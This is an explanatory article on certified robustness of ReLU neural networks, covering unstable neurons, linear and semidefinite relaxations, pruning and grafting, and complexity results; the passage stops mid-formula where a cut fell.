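# Certified robustness of neural networks: why it is expensive, and whether relaxing or pruning neurons makes it affordable

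## What a robustness certificate proves, and why unstable neurons make it costly

Certified robustness is the study of how to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. The need for it arose with adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, but the network misclassifies them. Researchers look for them by attacking the network, which means searching for a misclassified input close to a given one. A failed search proves little, since a better search may succeed later. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note that later attacks defeated several published defences.

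A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's classification stays the same everywhere in a stated region around one input, so no attack confined to that region can succeed. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs, and they are slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) wrote in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the hard cases often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. Most of the computation is due to neurons whose behaviour switches somewhere inside the region.

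### The claim a verifier has to prove

Most of this research concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network receives a list of numbers x (for an image, its pixel values) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes

z = Wa + b,

where a is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of z separately and hands the result on. One entry of z together with its ReLU is a neuron. The last layer has no ReLU; it outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, fit the same description, because an ordinary layer can reproduce any convolutional one.

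The region around the input x₀ is usually the perturbation ball of radius ε, the set of all x with |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j. Each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the "ball" is a cube. For colour photographs, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.1 is common. A certificate for such a ball covers a rotated or blurred version of the image only if that version lies inside the ball.

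The margin of the correct class y over a rival class k is the difference between their scores, f_y(x) − f_k(x). In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) formulate verification as finding the smallest value of this margin anywhere in the ball, for every rival k. If all these minima are positive, y wins everywhere in the ball and the certificate holds. A verifier doesn't need the exact minimum, because a proven lower bound is enough if it is positive. Nearly all the methods in the field that need little compute rely on this.

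### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier checks whether the margin stays positive and returns yes, no or unknown. It is sound if it never returns yes for a network that can fail in the region. It is complete if it always returns yes or no, given enough time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. An incomplete verifier typically only computes a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is negative, either the network is fragile or the bound is too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which.

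Complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice experimenters set a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under such a limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some questions unanswered. Unlike an incomplete verifier, though, it can answer more of them if given more time.

Even a sound verifier's certificate usually covers only a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the network that runs on a chip computes with rounded ones. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. With double-precision numbers and downward rounding, a machine working from left to right computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences in order and precision, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.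 They planted the behaviour deliberately, so the result is stronger evidence of what an attacker could conceal than of how rounding affects an honestly trained network.

### Three accuracies and the gap between them

A certificate concerns one input, and to describe a whole network researchers count over a test set. The number they would like to have is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the perturbation ball. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call this the true adversarial accuracy. It is rarely available, and three measurable figures surround it:

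verified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy ≤ standard accuracy.

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. It is an upper limit on the other two measures because the ball of allowed perturbations includes the unperturbed input. Robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under a particular attack. It can overestimate true robustness because the attack may miss failures. Verified accuracy is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have a certificate. It can underestimate true robustness because the verifier may run out of time or return a loose bound on a safe input. When all three are measured on the same test inputs, verified accuracy is no higher than robust accuracy, which is no higher than standard accuracy.

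The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack sometimes closes. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others, so its true robustness on that test set is 95.62%.

More often the gap is wide, and how wide depends heavily on how the network was trained. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives all three figures for two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 2/255. One came from adversarial training, that is, training on attacked images. It reached 88.23% standard accuracy and 73.26% robust accuracy, and 1.2% verified accuracy. The other came from certified training, which penalises a computed bound on the worst case, with the first network serving as its teacher.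 It scored 81.55%, 70.71% and 64.4%. (The verified figures cover only the first 500 test images, so 1.2% means six images.)

The first network's true robustness lies somewhere between about 1% and 73%, so it may be far from defenceless. The 1.2% shows that a good verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, could prove hardly anything about this network. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers have certified high robustness for adversarially trained models small enough to check. This makes pessimism about larger models hard to justify, though it proves nothing about any of them.

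Verified accuracy thus depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit. Xiao and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per image in most of their experiments, De Palma 600, and Tjeng and colleagues usually 1,200. Verified accuracies from different papers are comparable only if differences in verifier and time limit are taken into account.

### Stable and unstable neurons

The ReLU has two regimes. For a positive input it passes the number through unchanged, and the neuron is active. For a negative input it outputs zero, and the neuron is inactive. Before anything else, a verifier computes for each neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value z that can reach it from inputs in the ball. There are then three possibilities:

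- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active over the whole ball, and ReLU(z) = z there.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive over the whole ball, and ReLU(z) = 0 there.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: as far as the verifier can tell, it is active for some inputs and inactive for others.

Suppose every neuron is stable. Each ReLU then acts as multiplication by 1 or by 0, the same for every input in the ball, and a chain of weighted sums is itself one weighted sum. The margin collapses to w·x + c for some fixed weights w and constant c. To find its minimum, one pushes every pixel by ε in the direction that hurts:

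minimum = w·x₀ + c − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

When every neuron is stable, the check is exact and takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network, even if the network has a million neurons.

Each unstable neuron breaks this argument, because the margin then follows one linear formula on one side of the switch and a different one on the other. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own formula, so thirty unstable neurons allow over a billion. Many patterns never occur, and good verifiers rule out others in bulk, but the limit still depends on how many neurons are unstable, so the total number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need a case split, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need one.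 Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs largely because most of them were stable.

The unstable neuron ratio is the share of a network's neurons that are unstable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, measured it in adversarially trained image classifiers and found values from about 11% to 31% in five of them. A sixth, with 17.2 million parameters, had so many unstable neurons that the verifier ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

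Instability depends on the input and on ε as well as on the network, so the same neuron can be stable around one photograph and unstable around the next. Whether a verifier counts a neuron as unstable also depends on how tight the bounds l and u are. The quickest way to compute them is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through each layer and ignores how the neurons vary together. In the third layer of the MNIST models that Xiao and colleagues examined, the plain version of this method overstated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%, and an improved version by less than 36.8%. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from loose bounds, and a verifier can remove it by using more computation to tighten them.

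### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. This is the perturbation ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The network has two neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

We can treat f as the margin of the correct class in a two-class problem. At the centre of the square f is 2.5, and a certificate must prove that f > 0 over the whole square. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and there are four activation patterns to check.

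| Pattern | Where it applies | Formula for f | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| both active | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| only z₁ active | −x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| only z₂ active | x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| both inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The true minimum is 0.5, and f takes that value along the whole edge x₁ = 1. The four cases together are a certificate that the claim is true. The margin stays positive because the two neurons cannot both be large at once. Each reaches 2 only where the other is 0, z₁ at (1, 1) and z₂ at (1, −1). A method that needs less computation must still preserve enough of that link between the neurons, or it will fail to prove a true claim.

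If we move the ball's center to (0.8, 0) and shrink its radius to 0.1, z₁ and z₂ both stay between 0.6 and 1.0, so both neurons are active throughout the ball and f = 2.5 − 2x₁. The formula for the stable case then directly gives a minimum of 2.5 − 1.6 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

### Relaxing, pruning and grafting

If unstable neurons are the problem, one can handle them with less computation in the proof or have fewer of them in the network. The two approaches share some terms, so it is easy to lose track of which network a certificate applies to.

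A relaxation is a step in the proof that leaves the network's weights and standard accuracy unchanged. The verifier replaces the exact relation between a neuron's input and output with a larger, simpler set of input-output pairs that contains all the real ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this is safe because the minimum over the larger set cannot exceed the true minimum, so if it is positive, the true one is too. The certificate therefore covers the original network, but some true claims go unproved.

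Pruning deletes weights or neurons, and linearity grafting replaces a neuron's ReLU with a trainable linear function az + b. Both permanently change the network, so a certificate for the new network does not cover the original. Deleting the second neuron in the example leaves g = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁). At (1, −1), g equals 2.5 and f equals 0.5, so "the output exceeds 1" is true of g in a small region around that point but false of f. Here g is never smaller than f, so a lower bound on g gives no lower bound on f.

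*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) covers an exception, neurons that are stable for every valid input rather than just within one ball. These can be simplified without changing what the network computes, so a proof about the smaller network also holds for the larger one.

The phrase "relaxed neuron pruning", from the subtitle of the paper by Chen and colleagues, is the one most likely to mislead, because "relaxed" there describes the pruning rule. Ordinary pruning forces a neuron's output to zero, which is the same as grafting with a = 0 and b = 0. Their rule lets training choose a and b instead, and they certify the grafted networks. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, also relaxes the unstable neurons that remain after grafting, in the sense of "relax" used in proofs.

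## How linear relaxations bound a network, and what tighter ones cost

Relaxations differ in how closely they fit the unstable neurons they replace. A loose relaxation gives a lower bound on the network's minimum margin quickly, but the bound may be far below the true value. A tighter relaxation raises the bound but takes more computation.

The two-neuron example f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, shows the difference. The true minimum of f is 0.5, and a relaxation certifies the example only if its lower bound on f is positive.

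| Relaxation | Main cost | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | one pass with two numbers per neuron | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds | one backward pass for every layer | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes | the same, repeated at each optimisation step | −0.5 |
| Triangle | a linear programme with three inequalities per unstable neuron | −0.5 |
| Inequalities over a neuron's inputs | up to exponentially many inequalities per neuron, added as needed | 0.5 |
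| Joint constraints on several neurons | a convex hull for every group of neurons | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite | matrices with a row and a column for every neuron | 0.086 |

In what follows, r stands for a neuron's output, r = ReLU(z).

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps only l and u for each neuron. Suppose the values entering a layer z = Wa + b have ranges with centres c and half-widths d. The ranges of z then have

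centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|d,

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give an equivalent formula. The ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Each layer needs two matrix-vector products, so the whole computation takes about twice as long as running the network once.

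In the example both pixels have centre 0 and half-width 1. Both z₁ and z₂ therefore have half-width 2 and range from −2 to 2, and r₁ and r₂ range from 0 to 2. Intervals then give

f ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

This bound is too low by 2 because it allows both neurons to reach 2 at once. Even when two neurons share the same value between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives their difference a range of −1 to 1, although the difference is always 0. Most certified training still relies on interval arithmetic.

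### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep more of the connection between neurons by bounding each one with linear functions of the input. Stable neurons are already linear and lose nothing. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and no other straight line gives a tighter upper bound over the whole range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope can be chosen freely. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) built CROWN on such pairs of lines in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly, a method from the same period, is mathematically identical to CROWN, according to Baader and colleagues.

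The computation runs backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs r.
2. Replace every r that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every r that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of z that never exceeds the margin.
3. Substitute z = Wa + b, which turns it into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
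4. Repeat until only pixels remain, and minimise over the ball with the formula for a fully stable network.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Both outputs enter f with weight −1, so both take their upper lines:

f ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, which does not happen with interval bounds, and this reduces the error from 2 to 1. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At (1, 0), for instance, both neurons output 1, but their upper lines give 1.5 each.

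The lines require l and u for every neuron, so the verifier must run the backward computation for each earlier layer's neurons before it reaches the margin. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total at O(m²n³) operations, compared with roughly mn² for intervals. This is still practical for a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, where their search for the largest certifiable radius around CIFAR-10 images took about 17 seconds per image on one processor core.

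An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN instead sets the lower line's slope α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On the seven-layer network, this raised the average certified radius by 26% and the time per image from 9 seconds to 17.

### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

The slope with the smallest area is only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Take a single input x from −1 to 1 and the function

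h = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1.

Since ReLU(x) − x/2 = |x|/2, the true minimum of h is 0.1. Bounding ReLU(x) below by the line αx gives h ≥ (α − 1/2)x + 0.1. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.4, and α = 0 gives the same bound. Only α = 1/2 removes x from the bound and gives the exact minimum of 0.1.

Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this with a gradient-based procedure now known as α-CROWN. Each step computes the linear bounds and their gradients with respect to each slope α, then adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds. The bounds remain valid even if the search stops early. Repeating the bound computation at every step multiplies the amount of computation by the number of steps, but graphics processors handle this kind of arithmetic well.

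Searching over α does not improve the lower bound on f. Both outputs have negative weights, so the computation uses only the upper lines, which do not depend on α.

### The triangle

Instead of choosing one lower line, a verifier can impose both extreme ones together:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the convex hull of the ReLU over [l, u], that is, the smallest set without dents that contains it. Its base runs along the z-axis from l to 0 and has length −l, and its height is u, so

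area = −lu/2.

The area shrinks to zero as either l or u approaches zero, so a barely unstable neuron loosens the bounds only a little, while neurons whose ranges extend far on both sides of zero loosen them most. For a first-layer neuron whose range has centre c and half-width w, the area is (w² − c²)/2. This half-width is proportional to the ball's radius ε, so doubling ε at least quadruples the area, and other neurons become unstable as well.

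A single lower line gives a larger region than the triangle. The region's area is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1, and the smaller area is at most twice the triangle's. In the example, each neuron's region has area 8 with intervals, 4 with one lower line and 2 with the triangle.

Minimising the margin subject to these inequalities is a linear programme, which general-purpose solvers can handle. In the example, x = (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1. The triangle allows r₁ = r₂ = 1.5 there, so f can be as low as 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The upper lines alone already gave f ≥ −0.5, so the triangle does not improve on the linear bounds here.

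Salman and colleagues describe methods such as CROWN as greedy, layer-by-layer solutions of the relaxed problem. With the same l and u, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the triangle programme, because the region between the two lines always contains the triangle. Slope optimisation can do better only by also improving l and u in the earlier layers.

The number of variables and constraints in the programme is proportional to the number of neurons. The difficulty is the number of programmes to solve. The tightest version computes each neuron's l and u by solving separate programmes, and Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network could require millions of them. Verifiers often take l and u from linear bounds instead and solve a programme only for the margin.

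Even one linear programme can be slow to solve with a commercial solver. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) describes specialised solvers that come very close to the optimum in a fraction of the time. They work on the dual problem, attaching a penalty to each violated constraint and adjusting the penalties. Any non-negative penalties give a valid lower bound, so these solvers too can stop at any time. In large tests, Salman and colleagues found that solving the triangle programme exactly was less useful than one might hope.

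### How the error grows with depth

The triangle depends on the bounds l and u, which in every layer after the first are computed from relaxed versions of the earlier layers. Loose bounds make the triangle larger, which loosens the bounds in the next layer.

Suppose that f in the example is the value entering a further neuron, rather than the output. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so that neuron is stable and needs no relaxation at all. Linear bounds, however, put its lower end at −0.5. For the upper end they use the lower lines of z₁ and z₂:

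f ≤ 2.5 − α(z₁ + z₂) = 2.5 − 2αx₁ ≤ 2.5 + 2α.

CROWN's rule sets α = 1, because u equals |l|, and so the range becomes −0.5 to 4.5. The new neuron now counts as unstable, with a triangle of area 0.5 × 4.5/2 = 1.125. Optimising the slopes leads to α = 0 and an upper end of 2.5, which cuts the area to 0.625. The neuron remains unstable, and whatever comes after it inherits the error. (Intervals also find 2.5 for the upper end. The methods do not form a strict ranking, and a verifier can keep the better of two bounds.)

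Intervals are the clearest example of how fast the error can grow with depth. Suppose the weights entering each neuron have absolute values that add up to 4, and the range entering each ReLU is centred on zero. The ReLU halves the width of the range and the next weighted sum multiplies it by 4, so the width doubles from one layer to the next. After ten layers it has grown 1,024-fold, even if the values that really occur have not spread at all. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) observe in *PRIMA* that the error of relaxations that treat neurons one at a time can also grow exponentially with depth. The rate of growth depends on the weights, and therefore on training.

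### Inequalities over a neuron's inputs

The triangle is the tightest convex description of r in terms of z alone. But z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs a₁, …, aₙ, and a verifier that uses only the sum loses information about the individual inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes r in terms of those inputs instead.

Each input has a known range. Let pᵢ be the end of the range that makes wᵢaᵢ smallest and qᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let V(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I sit at their p-ends and all others at their q-ends. Now choose a set I and one further input h such that V(I) is still at least zero, but turns negative when h joins the set. Each such choice gives a valid inequality:

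r ≤ Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − pᵢ) + V(I)(aₕ − pₕ)/(qₕ − pₕ),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, these inequalities give the exact convex hull of the neuron over the box of its inputs.

In the example, the first neuron has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, with both p-ends at −1 and both q-ends at 1. Moving one input to its p-end gives V = 0 and moving both gives −2, so there are two valid choices:

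r₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and r₁ ≤ x₂ + 1.

Their average is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, the upper line of the triangle, so the two together are stronger. For the second neuron, where x₂ has a negative weight, the same steps give r₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Taking the inequality with x₂ from each pair,

f ≥ 2.5 − (x₂ + 1) − (1 − x₂) = 0.5.

This is exact, even though no inequality includes both neurons. They are linked through the pixel they share, x₂. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so it can be far larger than in this example.

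The drawback is the number of inequalities, which for a neuron with d inputs of non-zero weight can reach ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ of those inputs. That is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 1.8 million for twenty. A solver can avoid listing them all by solving the triangle programme, finding the inequality that the solution violates most, adding it and solving again. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to d. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a verifier called OptC2V on this loop. Their faster verifier, FastC2V, uses the new inequalities in a backward computation like CROWN's, and in their tests it outperformed the best result possible with triangles alone.

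De Palma and colleagues later solved the same relaxation on graphics processors. One of their solvers keeps only a small, growing set of the inequalities, and another needs memory proportional to the size of the network. Both produced better bounds than a commercial solver in about a tenth of the time. The inequalities use the ranges of a neuron's inputs but omit its own l and u, which other methods may have tightened. The team found that without l and u, the supposedly stronger relaxation can be looser than the triangle.

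In deeper layers, the inequalities also lose information because they treat a neuron's inputs as able to vary independently within their ranges. This is true of pixels but usually false of the outputs of earlier neurons.

### Joint constraints on several neurons

A verifier can also constrain several outputs of one layer together. In the example, the two values z₁ and z₂ satisfy

|z₁| + |z₂| = |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| = 2 max(|x₁|, |x₂|) ≤ 2,

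so the pair (z₁, z₂) stays inside a diamond, whereas the separate ranges allow the whole square around it. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2 ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

Adding the two triangle lines gives the same expression with 2 in place of 1. With the joint constraint,

f ≥ 2.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 − 1 = 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5,

which is again the exact minimum.

kPoly introduced such constraints for groups of k ReLU neurons, and PRIMA greatly reduced the computation they require. For each group, PRIMA first bounds the sums and differences of the z-values, which requires 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities (8 for a pair, 26 for a group of three). It then splits the resulting region into up to 2ᵏ parts according to which neurons are active, so that every ReLU is linear within each part. Finally, it computes a convex set that contains all the parts and whose faces are the joint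 constraints. Müller and colleagues derive the inequality above in an example with almost the same diamond.

Computing the convex hull is the slow step. The standard exact method takes several minutes for a single group of four neurons. PRIMA takes less than 50 milliseconds by computing a slightly larger set, which keeps the proof sound. The number of groups is also a problem. A layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three, so PRIMA selects some of them and limits how much they overlap. Müller and colleagues found that many groups of three worked better than fewer large ones.

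They compared the methods on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with five layers and 510 neurons, at ε = 0.026, using the first 1,000 test images. An attack left 842 images correctly classified, so no sound verifier could certify more than that. DeepPoly's linear bounds certified about 160. OptC2V certified 429 at 137 seconds per image, kPoly 441 at 307 seconds, and PRIMA 510 at 159 seconds. PRIMA thus certified about three times as many images as DeepPoly, but left 332 undecided even on this small network. PRIMA also tightened l and u with additional linear and mixed-integer programmes, so its lead does not measure the effect of joint constraints alone.

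The ranking also depends on the network. On a larger MNIST network from certified training, at ε = 0.3, kPoly certified 736 of a possible 804 images, OptC2V 771 and PRIMA 775. Tighter relaxations gain less on a network that training has already made easy to certify.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation starts from a description of the ReLU without any case split. The conditions

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r(r − z) = 0

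hold exactly when r = ReLU(z): the equation forces r to be 0 or z, and the inequalities force it to be the larger of the two. The equation contains products of variables, which makes the problem hard. One can collect all the products in a matrix, P = vvᵀ, where v lists the number 1, the pixels and the neuron outputs. Every condition is then linear in the entries of P. What remains difficult is the requirement that P be the product of a single vector with itself. The relaxation drops this and asks only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can handle that condition, and the relaxed matrix still records how every neuron varies with every other.

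In the example, write S = r₁ + r₂ and D = r₁ − r₂. Adding the equations r₁² = r₁z₁ and r₂² = r₂z₂ and then completing the squares gives

(S − x₁)² + (D − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

So S is at most x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, which gives f ≥ 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.086. The relaxation allows a matrix with S = 1 + √2, so it cannot prove a better bound without further constraints. This bound certifies the network, which the triangle relaxation fails to do, but it is looser than the one from the joint constraint.

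The matrix has a row and a column for every pixel and neuron, so its size grows with the square of the network's size. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) shrink it in two ways. The first, already known, splits the matrix into smaller ones that each cover two neighbouring layers. The second removes active stable neurons by substituting their linear formulas. If two layers of 100 neurons have 30 unstable neurons each and the rest are active, the matrix for that pair shrinks from 201 rows to 61. They call this step "pruning", but it happens only inside the proof. The substitution loosens the bound because it creates products between distant layers. The smaller matrices have no entries for these products, so linear bounds have to be used instead.

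Semidefinite methods normally solve a separate programme for each rival class. Boyer and colleagues combine all the rivals in one programme, which helps most when there are many classes. For an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, their method certified 71 of 100 images and took about 84 minutes per image, compared with over 13 hours for the original semidefinite method. For a CIFAR-100 network with 100 classes, at ε = 0.001, it certified 121 of 139 images in about 35 minutes each, while an older method took almost 26 hours on the one image they tried. But on a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, an older layer-by-layer version did better, certifying 41 of 96 images in about 9 minutes each, while their method certified 25 in 98 minutes each.

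## What theorems say about the cost of certification

Theorems partly explain why even tight relaxations leave some inputs undecided and why complete verifiers run out of time. Some results from complexity theory imply that no complete verifier is fast on every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Others show that no fixed relaxation gives exact bounds for every network. Nearly all of these are worst-case results, with proofs that construct a difficult network that may not resemble a trained one.

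### Writing a logic problem as a network

In complexity theory, verification means deciding whether the ball contains an adversarial example, so a "no" answer certifies robustness. In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for such questions, Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. "Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

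The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, set out the four components that the network needs, with 0 for false, 1 for true and δ for a small constant:

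- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- and(c₁, …, cₘ) = c₁ + … + cₘ
- bool(x) = ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x + δ − 1)

The "or" component outputs 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The "and" component adds up the outputs of the m clauses, so its total is m only if every clause is true.

The fourth component, bool(x), excludes fractional inputs, which would otherwise make the translation incorrect. For example, the clauses "X or X or X" and "not X or not X or not X" contradict each other, but x = 1/2 gives an output of 1 for both. Between 0 and 1, bool(x) equals δ only at the two ends, so requiring bool(x) = δ for every variable forces each one to be 0 or 1. The network then has an input that meets all the conditions exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The network's size is roughly proportional to the formula's, so a fast complete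 verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange reworked the proof because the original handled fractional values incorrectly and had a gap in its argument that the problem is in NP. That argument relied on guessing a violating input and running the network on it, without showing that such an input has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Fixing those choices makes the network linear, so a linear programme can either find a violating input or prove that none exists for that pattern.

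By this argument, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, not the inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a network with no ReLUs can be verified with a single linear programme.

### Small networks, few inputs and rough answers

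Hardness holds even for shallow or simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves it for one hidden layer and a threshold on a single output, which is the form of a margin check. This result holds for any input region that contains an open set, as every perturbation ball does. In 2018, Weng and colleagues had already proved hardness for deep networks with a single output.

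Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard. So if P ≠ NP, then for any given factor, every polynomial-time bounding method is off by more than that factor on some network.

Certification is more tractable for networks with few inputs. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers, each at most n neurons wide, divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is linear. A program can list these regions and solve a linear programme on each. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are at most about 10,000 regions, which is manageable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent is at least 784 and this approach is infeasible.

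Froese and colleagues show that any algorithm is very unlikely to keep d out of the exponent. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, all connected to one another. They turn this into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs. Its largest output is k + k(k−1)/2 if such a group exists, and at least 1 lower if not (for three colours, 6 against at most 5). A method that removed d from the exponent would find these groups faster than is possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, holds that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

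### Counting activation patterns

Sälzer and Lange's argument also yields a simple complete verifier, which solves one linear programme for each activation pattern of the unstable neurons. U unstable neurons have at most 2ᵁ patterns, and removing or stabilising k of these neurons divides this maximum by 2ᵏ. Going from 30 unstable neurons to 20 cuts it from about 1.07 billion to about 1.05 million. This assumes that the change does not destabilise any other neuron, which pruning can do because it alters the values that reach later layers.

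*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the same exponential growth in solvers that split every ReLU into two cases. *Reluplex* postpones the splits and often avoids many of them, but its worst case is still exponential.

The count is only an upper limit, and with few inputs most patterns cannot occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane in the input space. U hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

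C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

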